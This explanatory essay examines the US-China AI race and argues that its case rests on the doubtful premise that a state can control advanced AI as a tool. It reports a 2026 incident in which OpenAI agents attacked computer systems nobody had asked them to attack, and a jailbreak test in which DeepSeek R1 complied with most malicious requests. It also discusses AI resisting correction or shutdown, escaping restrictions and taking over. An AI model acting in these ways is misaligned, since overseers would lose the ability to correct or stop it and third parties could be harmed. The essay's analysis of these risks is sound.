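# Could advanced AI be a reliable tool of a state such as China, and what would that mean for the AI race?

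## The AI race between the United States and China: background

The companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) are based in the United States and China, and the rivalry between the two countries over the technology is called the AI race. A common argument is that the United States must build advanced AI quickly because China will build it anyway and use it to dominate. People who make this argument usually assume that whoever builds such AI will be able to direct it, and much of their argument depends on that assumption.

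### Who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, released or not. In both the United States and China, companies build it, while governments subsidise, regulate and buy it. The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; Meta and SpaceXAI also compete near the top. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), the main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; DeepSeek; Z.ai (or Zhipu AI), which makes the GLM models; and the e-commerce group Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

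Their ranking changes fast. In July 2026, shortly after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released newer models.

### How large the American lead is

Analysts usually measure the American lead in months, by how long ago an American company released a model as good as the best Chinese one is now. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability score, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, ranging from four to 14. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, while OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, scored 144.9. DeepSeek was therefore about seven and a half months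 behind, though this estimate is rough because the margin of error on its score runs from 141 to 147.

Estimates from 2026 fall in much the same range. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own estimate for V4, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), was three to six months. In the latest estimate, from October, DeepSeek's researchers said their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they lost all access to the outputs of American models, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

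Other reports make the gap look almost closed. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, reports around 3%. These figures are compatible with a lead of many months, because a percentage difference in test scores does not convert into time at any fixed rate, and the race argument depends on time. On Epoch AI's scale, DeepSeek-V3.2 was only 5% below GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released ten days later, but it was still more than seven months behind.

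Estimates of how many months Chinese models trail American ones are also uncertain. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, gives one figure for the current gap and another based on the long-run trend, because a trend line hides sudden jumps in either direction. Public comparisons such as CAISI's also leave out models that companies haven't released. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than three to nine months.

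### Why chips matter to it

Developers train a model by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and then need more chips to run the finished model for customers. American companies, especially Nvidia, design the best chips. The United States bans sales of the most advanced chips to China, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports, and has been widening its controls since October 2022.

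Anthropic argues at length in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that these controls hold China back. The company competes with the Chinese developers and would gain from a wider lead. It calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI and cites an analysis predicting that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months with tighter controls.

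Chinese developers have made up for the shortage partly by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. They have also trained their models on answers from better American models, which is called distillation. Both became harder in the autumn of 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. American developers also got better at detecting distillation. Anthropic disclosed in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation campaigns.

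US chip curbs and safeguards against distillation seem to be affecting Chinese AI development. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that Z.ai missed the November date for its next flagship model, partly because of the safeguards. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas chips entirely.

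Some observers argue, with some justification, that a shortage of chips pushes developers to use them more efficiently. One specialist told the German broadcaster DW that the chip curbs had made Chinese developers more creative and efficient, and Z.ai says that its GLM-5.4, released in November, matches models about three or four times its size. Anthropic replies that developers need chips to run the experiments that lead to efficiency gains. The delay at Z.ai, and Moonshot's forecast of a longer wait between releases if it loses its overseas chips, fit Anthropic's account better.

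In a post on the forum LessWrong titled *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part that derives from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If American companies slowed down, the second part would have less to draw on. China might therefore need a good deal longer than seven months to close a seven-month lead during an American pause, though nobody has a firm number for how long.

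### Some terms

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task on computers or in the physical world with little supervision. An agent may act on a bad decision before its user can reject it, as they could reject bad advice from a chatbot.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone with enough computing power can run or alter it. Many leading Chinese developers have released their models this way, though Anthropic sees them starting to withhold their best ones. Developers give up control of a model when they publish it this way. In its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI noted that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, however strong they are. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by only four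 months on average.

Alignment is how closely an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Developers can often find and correct poor alignment. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people cannot correct or stop them.

Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. No such system is on the market, but the current American administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), for example, said the November rule covered "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", meaning the kind of hardware already used in data centres. An American official who talks of winning on super intelligence may only mean existing technology, such as chips and chatbots.

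### Four contests with one name

People use the word "race" for at least four contests, and what is true of one may be false of another.

AI companies compete for customers within each country as much as between countries. OpenAI's next release is a bigger competitive threat to Anthropic than most Chinese models are.

States compete to put AI to economic use in factories, hospitals and offices. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described this as the real aim of Chinese policy. By his account, Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will lift many sectors at once, and national programmes such as "AI Plus" serve that end. He says they are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can. It is hard to say what winning this economic competition would mean. *Most Technologies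 Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that electricity, cars and computers made a few inventors and founders rich but left the balance of power about where it was, and that every developed country now has all three.

A temporary lead matters more in military use, since it can decide a war. Anthropic reports that China's army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks by itself. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic says, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it. With advanced AI, Anthropic adds, "the regime that controls it" could field new military capabilities within weeks. The essay presents such a lead as less worrying. It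 compares AI to the stealth bomber, which left America's rivals with planes that were only somewhat worse.

Of the four contests, only the race to build superintelligence first has anything like a finish line. The argument is that AI good enough to do AI research would build better AI, which would do better research, and so on, until a lead of a few months became a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to overpower every rival. The essay compares this to the atomic bomb, which a country either has or lacks. Written before GPT-5, it considers such a leap unlikely while computing power is scarce. That doubt is less convincing now that AI does a growing part of the work of building new AI. But the essay is still right that the leap that would make winning decisive would also leave the winner almost no time to check that the AI still did what anyone wanted. People who dismiss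 that danger as science fiction therefore cannot consistently insist that the race must be won whatever the consequences.

Anthropic warns against the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, though Anthropic still uses the word. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) describes the United States as sprinting to superintelligence and China as running a marathon. If he is right, China's clear determination to lead in the economic use of AI is weak evidence that it is racing for superintelligence.

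### Racing as a game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple way to analyze when two states will race. Suppose the United States and China each decide, once and without seeing the other's decision, whether to race or hold back. The table shows how good each outcome is for each country, with the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
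|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are invented, and for now only their order matters. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing in either case. The table is symmetrical, so the same is true of China, and both race and get 2 each.

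This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. A state that switched to holding back would drop from 2 to 1. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state could move from 3 to 4 by breaking it. This kind of game is called a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. A promise to hold back is worth little here, since each side would want to break it even if it were sure the other would keep its word.

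The game changes if a state that races alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the prize is smaller than it looked or because the winner can't direct the AI it builds. If China races, the United States still prefers to race, by 2 to 1. But if China holds back, the United States now prefers to hold back as well, by 3 to 2. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both hold back, and both states prefer the second. In this game, called an assurance game or stag hunt, each state will race only if it fears that the other is racing.

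If the United States believes China will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, on average, while racing is worth 2 whatever China does. The United States should therefore hold back if it thinks Chinese restraint is more likely than not. The required probability rises with *T*, the payoff from racing alone. Holding back is the better choice when *p* is greater than 1/(4 − *T*), as long as *T* is below 3. This threshold is one half when *T* is 2 and about 83% when *T* is 2.8. Once *T* passes 3, racing is better however much the United States trusts China, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Talks such as those between Presidents Trump and Xi in 2026 can raise *p*, which may be enough for both sides to hold back in an assurance game but doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma unless the talks also change the payoffs.

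The table leaves out that real states choose more than once and can watch each other. Its larger simplification is the payoff of 4 for the state that races alone, which assumes that the state ends up with AI it can use. This assumption is easy to miss because the table treats each country as a single player that both decides whether to race and collects the winnings. But companies build the AI, and it may or may not do as it is told. This leaves open whether a state can direct the AI its companies build.

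## The argument that a rival will build it anyway

American politicians of both parties say the country must not slow down on AI because China won't. The legal site Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, who wants to beat China by innovating faster instead of regulating, and Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, who warns that if America falls behind China on AI it will "fall behind everywhere". Lobbyists have used the same argument to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was saying that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*). President Trump's version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"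 (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

Slogans like these leave out most of the steps between "China is building AI" and "the United States must not slow down".

### Five premises

Written out in full, the race argument has five premises:

1. Whoever leads in advanced AI gains a very large or even decisive advantage.
2. The rival's victory would be much worse than ours.
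3. The leader will be able to use the AI as its tool.
4. The rival will build advanced AI whatever we do.
5. Racing does not add more danger than it removes.

A tool here means an AI that reliably does what a government directs, that the government can correct or stop, and that nobody else can redirect.

People who write about the argument usually divide it differently. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs it from four assumptions, and control appears only within the assumption that whoever successfully controls AGI gains a decisive advantage. Mateusz, in a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, divides it into four theses, none specifically about control. Making control a separate premise makes it easier to see what happens if only that premise is false.

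If a lead in AI brings only a modest advantage, a country that falls behind can recover. The United States would still want good AI, for the same reasons it wants good semiconductors, but it could spend an extra six months on safety without risking its independence. If a Chinese victory would be only slightly worse than an American one, the United States has little reason to take large risks to prevent it.

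The country that wins the race gains no power from it if it can't use the AI as its tool, however strong the AI is. One country may also be able to control its AI when the other can't. If only China would lose control, the United States would face the risk of an accident in China, but not of Chinese domination. If the United States is the one that would lose control, racing brings it closer to an accident of its own.

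If China would instead hold back as long as the United States did, the United States would create the competitor it fears by racing. This is the assurance game described earlier.

The last premise, about danger, is harder to overturn than it looks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the same prisoner's dilemma as the earlier table, except that a country left behind gets 0 instead of 1. To allow for catastrophic risks, they cut the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race. But 1 is better than 0, so each country still does better by racing. Danger changes this only if it makes a mutual race worse than being left behind, or winning alone worse than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge the first possibility in a footnote, suggesting that human extinction might be much worse than an adversary's dominance.

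### Three versions of the argument

People who say that China will build advanced AI anyway may mean that China will dominate us, that China will build it carelessly, or that restraint by one side achieves nothing. They often switch between these claims without noticing, though the claims rest on different premises.

The domination version needs all five. China has to build the AI, keep it obedient and use it against everyone else.

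The careless-rival version does not require China to be able to use its AI as a tool. If a Chinese company built a superintelligence and lost control of it, the Chinese government would gain nothing, and Americans would be in as much danger as anyone in Beijing. The threat in this version arises because premise 3 is false for China. This version also does not depend on China's political system, since a careless democracy would be just as dangerous. It does require evidence that Chinese developers are more careless than American ones, and a reason to think an American lead would help.

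Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese developers are careless. It says that, as of 2025, only three of the 13 top Chinese developers had published any results of safety tests, and none had published tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also cites a test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. That big difference concerns misuse, which is a separate problem from whether a developer can keep its model under control.

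It is also unclear how winning would help. A careful American system doesn't prevent a careless Chinese one from appearing seven months later. The United States would have to use its lead to defend against the Chinese system or to force China to be careful. If it used its own AI for that, the AI would have to be a reliable tool, so the argument would again assume that a state can control advanced AI, this time the United States. Alternatively, it could slow China directly, for example by withholding chips. That may well be sensible, but it doesn't require American companies to go faster.

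The futility version assumes only that China will build advanced AI whatever the United States does. If that is true, an American pause changes who builds the AI and perhaps little else. But if the same AI will arrive at the same time whoever builds it, speeding up is as pointless as holding back, so an argument for speeding up needs a reason from one of the other two versions. The assumption is also less certain if, as tilmanr and Schaeffer argue, an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers too.

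### Who makes the argument

The argument predates the present administration. Mateusz quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, warning the Senate in May 2023 that regulation might slow American industry and let China get ahead. In Mateusz's account, though, the idea of a race for lasting dominance became prominent only in 2024, largely through two essays, Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner's chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* is still the fullest statement of the domination version of the argument.

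Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would quickly advance military technology by decades. He thought the resulting advantage could be enough to defeat even a nuclear power. Better sensors would find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage its warheads, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile it had left. He called a safety treaty "fanciful" because a country that secretly broke it could gain a permanent lead. He proposed instead that democracies get about two years ahead, use part of that lead for safety work if they had to, and offer China a deal once it knew it had lost.

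Aschenbrenner considered controlling advanced AI a hard research problem. He expected "extreme safety risks" and thought the United States might have to stop for six months in the middle of the most dangerous period. Yet in the same chapter he assumed that a dictator with superintelligence would have solved this problem, and imagined robot soldiers and police "programmed to be perfectly obedient".

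Anthropic's policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, published in May 2026, is more moderate. It describes one future in which the United States has secured the one-to-two-year lead Anthropic hopes for, and democracies set the rules for the technology. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind and China puts AI to use faster. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and more exports of American AI. It also argues that a close race is itself bad for safety, since companies would feel pressure to release models without proper precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate. On that view, a wide lead is partly a way to make racing unnecessary, which only works if the leader slows down once ahead.

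Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which mostly argues for slowing down. He proposes a three-step plan for holding back capabilities until safety work catches up, but thinks democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. In the passage explaining why, which Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*, Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He says Chinese projects will run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if the Chinese projects avoid those risks, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

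Amodei's argument is cleverer than Bessent's. He combines the claim that China would be careless with AI and the claim that it would use AI to dominate others, so a Chinese lead is bad whether or not China can control its AI. But he has to assume that American companies will do better, and their record in his own essay is worse than his phrase "carefully preventing" suggests. One of his two reasons for slowing down is an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

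Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

### How much a lead is worth

The strongest form of the first premise is that a lead in AI brings a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for advantages large enough to make "complete world domination" possible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder could keep its position indefinitely, but says it is "not at all clear" that AI will give anyone such an advantage.

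The argument depends heavily on how large a lead a country would need for a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect, because AI might produce a century's worth of military progress in less than a decade.

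Aschenbrenner's own figures suggest that present leads are too short for this. If a century of progress took ten years, the average American lead of seven months would equal about six years of military technology. That is a real edge, but much smaller than the gap in the Gulf War. His answer is that AI might improve itself so fast that a few months would separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. That could happen, but the argument would then depend on a sudden leap, which, as noted, would leave the winner almost no time to check its AI.

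Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suggest that a country may need a large lead in AI to defeat its rival, such as AI at capability level 30 while the rival is still at level 15. People who favour racing seem to imagine some level at which a one-level lead is enough. A large lead would be hard to keep. AI companies are generally thought to reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only the top level would stop the best-resourced state hackers from stealing a model. A rival that couldn't steal the leader's AI might sabotage its data centres instead.

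Even a wide lead in AI models doesn't automatically give a country a stronger military. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, complains that Amodei treats national power as if it were a ranking of models. AI-driven drones also require minerals, factories, electricity and trained engineers, and the finished drones have to reach the battlefield. A country can lead in mathematical reasoning but trail in robotics. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, says that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them fastest and connects them best to military data and command systems. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, likewise notes that a state might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from inventing it.

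Anthropic concedes much of this. It ranks model intelligence as the most important front of the competition but says that "intelligence alone is not sufficient", and in its bad scenario for 2028 China gains ground with slightly worse models because it adopts them faster. If that is right, the side with the best model could still lose. The objection is strongest for the next few years. It would weaken if AI learned to design and run the factories itself, as Aschenbrenner expects, so its strength depends on how quickly robots improve.

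A more basic difficulty is that countries often fail to get their way even against much weaker opponents. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and also North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have driven off outsiders with Stone Age technology. The island is a poor example, since nobody has much reason to conquer it. The wars are better examples, but the United States cared about casualties and its reputation, and a more ruthless state would need a smaller advantage. China is also a much harder target because it has nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that a nuclear power could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Nobody can be sure of this, since superintelligence doesn't exist yet, but it is at least as well grounded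 as the prediction that the deterrent would fail.

The evidence therefore supports the weaker form of the premise, that a lead in a particular capability, such as finding flaws in software, can matter a great deal if the other side has no defence. The claim that a lead of several months would lead to world domination is a guess.

A guess can be dangerous if governments act on it. Rivals might fear what *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling", in which the leader uses its advantage to end their existence as independent states. A government that expected to be trampled might consider risking nuclear war to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would attack another over activity that looks harmless, though they note that the United States was willing to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. So the first premise counts partly against the fifth, because a more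 convincing promise of a decisive American advantage gives China more reason to stop the United States from getting it, which makes racing for it more dangerous.

### How much worse a Chinese victory would be

Anthropic fears powerful AI in the hands of an authoritarian government because it could replace the people who watch, arrest and imprison everyone else. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people for this work, and those people can refuse. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers could not manage alone. Aschenbrenner adds that a ruler with an obedient robot army would no longer have to fear a coup or a popular revolt, so a dictatorship might become permanent for the first time.

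This is a serious argument, and it applies to other countries as well as China. An American president with an obedient robot army wouldn't need the consent of soldiers either. Mateusz warns that a race could concentrate power in a small group made up of the US government and AI companies, and erode the democracy it was supposed to protect. Aschenbrenner himself writes that anyone with this power would face a "terrible temptation" to use it.

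The United States starts with contested elections, independent courts and a press that can report on abuses, all of which the Chinese Communist Party has spent decades preventing in China. These institutions would make a seizure of power harder, at least at first. But they work partly because governments need the cooperation of millions of people, and AI might remove that need in any country. Anyone who relies on the second premise should therefore want strict limits on what the American government and American companies may do with AI, though some of the people who talk most about beating China want fewer limits.

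It also matters for whom a Chinese victory would be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish whether racing serves a country's own interests from whether it would be good for the world. A Chinese victory would clearly be worse for the United States, since no country wants a rival to hold overwhelming power over it. Whether it would be much worse for a Brazilian or a Nigerian depends on what each winner would do abroad, which is harder to predict. Repression at home doesn't prove that a government intends to conquer other countries, and Aschenbrenner admits he doesn't know what the Chinese leadership intends. The premise is still more likely true than false. But it compares two human governments, so it gives no reason to prefer an uncontrolled American superintelligence to an uncontrolled Chinese one.

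### Strong enough to overturn the world, yet obedient

Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei "imagines a technological revolution without a corresponding political revolution". Amodei writes in one part of his essay that AI may soon escape human control, yet in the passage on China he treats it as a tool of familiar governments in a familiar rivalry. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that became powerful enough to make factories, alliances and nuclear weapons irrelevant.

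This criticism is slightly unfair to Amodei's view of China, because he allows that Chinese projects may fail to control their AI, but it is fair to what he assumes about the American side and to the race argument generally. Rendall and colleagues make the point in terms of international relations: a state with a decisive advantage could replace today's anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but an AI that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch". They compare people trying to control a hostile superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult, citing Anthony Aguirre among others.

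The tension is not quite a contradiction, because AI could become powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage before it becomes very hard to control. There would then be a period in which a state could win and still be in charge. If AI becomes very hard to control first, there is no such period, and no state wins the race. Mateusz describes a case like this, in which an AI could take over or badly destabilise civilisation but could not reliably tilt the balance of power towards the country that built it.

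The best reply for the race argument is that AI could decide a war or a cyber campaign long before it is hard to control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state subdues its rivals while their nuclear weapons still work. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure might be enough for subnuclear dominance, as might much better drones, and neither obviously requires a superintelligence.

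Some evidence supports this reply. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. So a model can be valuable for national security and still do useful work at its users' direction. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Chhabra, of Anthropic, estimates that American models are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and says such a lead in advanced cyber capabilities "really matters".

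However, this reply makes control easier by making the prize smaller. Subnuclear dominance leaves China with its nuclear deterrent, and a prize short of domination can't justify the risks that people might accept to avoid being dominated for ever. Hacking is also a poor example of AI that stays obedient, because an AI that can break into other people's computers may be able to escape its own restrictions. The OpenAI incident that alarmed Amodei was a series of cyberattacks, and he worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. If he is right, the period in which such AI is both powerful and easy to control could be short.

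So the argument that a rival will build it anyway is a good reason to stay ahead in cyber defence and drones, but a much weaker reason to race to superintelligence. Beall (2025) made a similar distinction in testimony to the US House committee on China. He wanted the military to adopt AI in days instead of months or years, and America to out-compete China commercially and militarily. But he said the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and he was open to a deal with Beijing on superintelligence if the two sides could verify it.

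## What it would take for an AI to be a tool of a state

The race argument assumes that the country with the best AI can use it as a tool. For that, five conditions have to hold, and any one of them can fail while the others hold:

1. The AI does what its operator directs.
2. The operator can correct it and stop it.
3. The operator answers to the state.
4. No outsider or faction can redirect it.
5. All of this stays true as the AI grows more capable, and in situations nobody has tested it in.

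### How the conditions can fail

A state that wants an AI to follow orders would have to decide how far the AI should interpret them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) uses four kinds of control described by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, an AI follows orders to the letter. Under implicit control it adds common sense, and under intention-based control it works out what the person giving the order probably wants. Under delegated control it does what it thinks people would approve of, without waiting for an order. An AI that takes orders literally is dangerous because, if a government told it to stop a cyberattack, it might shut down the whole country's internet. But the more an AI interprets its orders, the harder it is for the operator to predict what it will do.

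An AI that carries out orders may still resist correction. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) follows Soares and colleagues in calling an AI corrigible if it cooperates when people try to shut it down or change its goals, even though it has incentives to resist. Even if the AI is willing to stop, its operator might not dare to shut it down because the power grid and the army no longer work without it.

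A company might control its AI well but refuse to do what the government asks. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control from the developer's point of view, so this case would not count, even though the government never had control. A thief, or a faction in the security services, could also take over an AI that obeys whoever holds the passwords. Making the AI more obedient would not prevent this, and it would make the passwords more valuable.

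The condition about growth and untested situations is the hardest to check. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a shorthand for the problem:

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

Here *C*<sub>AI</sub> is what AI systems can do at time *t*, and *C*<sub>control</sub> is the combined ability of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. The gap *G* widens whenever *C*<sub>AI</sub> grows faster than *C*<sub>control</sub>. If the gap is widening, a state that controls this year's AI can't assume it will control next year's, though a widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed. Neither quantity has a unit of measurement.

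Testing gives only limited evidence of how an AI will behave once deployed. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of worrying properties in AI systems, such as deception and self-replication, and could not be confident that the results of any of them would carry over to real use. They think researchers may never be able to get such evidence responsibly for the most dangerous properties. For example, researchers can't give an AI a real chance to seize power to test whether it declines.

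### Owners, allies and employers

A state can own an AI that it can't direct, much as a person can own a horse that nobody can ride.

An AI can also serve a state's interests without being its tool. Suppose a ruler orders a war that would ruin the country, and the AI refuses. The AI may understand the national interest better than the ruler does, but the ruler doesn't control it. Chatbots already refuse orders on a small scale. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, notes that ChatGPT won't help anyone mix a poison, not even an OpenAI employee (in the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*). OpenAI intends this, and it is sensible, but other software doesn't refuse its user's instructions. Aguirre concludes that a superhuman AI will either completely obey some human chain of command or be "more sovereign, like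 people".

A sovereign AI might still be friendly. The essay *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that an AI with its own goals would be more likely to cooperate with people or avoid them than to subjugate them. That would make human survival more likely, but it would not support the race argument. A state with such an AI would have an ally or a hired force, which would obey only while obeying served its own goals and could offer Beijing the same terms.

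### Who the state is

A state's leader, ruling party, army and laws can require different things, and when they conflict an AI can obey only one of them. If an American president gave an illegal order, an AI that followed the law would refuse it, while an AI that obeyed the president would carry it out. People might call either one a tool of the United States, but Americans would have much more to fear from the one that obeyed the president.

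The question already arises in provisions that allow a government "any lawful use" of an AI, because they leave open who decides what is lawful. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that Congress can't foresee every choice involved in building a government AI, but shouldn't rely on the executive's good faith. It proposes that the executive get congressional approval before certain high-risk deployments. China has a different version of the problem because its army belongs to the Communist Party.

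The law is the most attractive authority for an AI to obey, but the law alone can't make it obey. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that licences, liability and sanctions all depend on the state's ability to compel obedience, and that a superintelligence might predict and neutralise any attempt to limit it. A legal duty on an AI therefore works only if somebody can already control it.

### Aguirre's argument that AI absorbs power

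Aguirre's *Control Inversion*, also from 2025, makes the fullest case against the idea that a state could use superintelligence as a tool. It says that people have meaningful control of an AI only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. An AI could meet all five conditions and still be the tool of a company or a thief, because none of the conditions concerns the state.

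Aguirre gives three arguments that nobody will have this kind of control over superintelligence on the present path.

One view is that people who try to restrain a superintelligence are in a contest with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and will lose it no matter what restraints they start with. Many who hold this kind of view also think the loss would be permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports their belief that if someone activates a superintelligence before solving alignment, nobody will ever be able to regain control of it or change its goals.

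Aguirre's next argument is more unusual, because it applies even to a perfectly aligned AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a map of opinions about AI risk, counts 12 speakers who argue that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity, but only four who argue that the gap in intelligence makes AI uncontrollable. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine a chief executive who experiences time 50 times more slowly than the company does. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, nearly 17 days pass for the company. As Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explains in *Import AI 435*, the staff mean well but can't wait weeks for each decision, so they find ways to work around the boss. Clark finds the argument "quite persuasive", even though his own company is in the race.

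The last of the three arguments is that circumstances make developers unlikely to build strong controls, even where they could. Companies and countries are competing, customers want to hand over more decisions, and AI systems may spread beyond anyone's control. This argument is the easiest of the three to accept. It also means that racing to build an AI tool makes the winner less likely to have one.

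Aguirre concludes from these arguments that AI will increasingly absorb power rather than grant it to its users, as a tool does. A tool lets its user do more, while an AI that absorbs power takes over more of its users' decisions as it does more. If he is right, winning the race to superintelligence would only determine which country releases a power that no one can control. Aguirre adds in *Keep the Future Human* that if humanity loses control to AI, the Chinese Communist Party loses control of China too.

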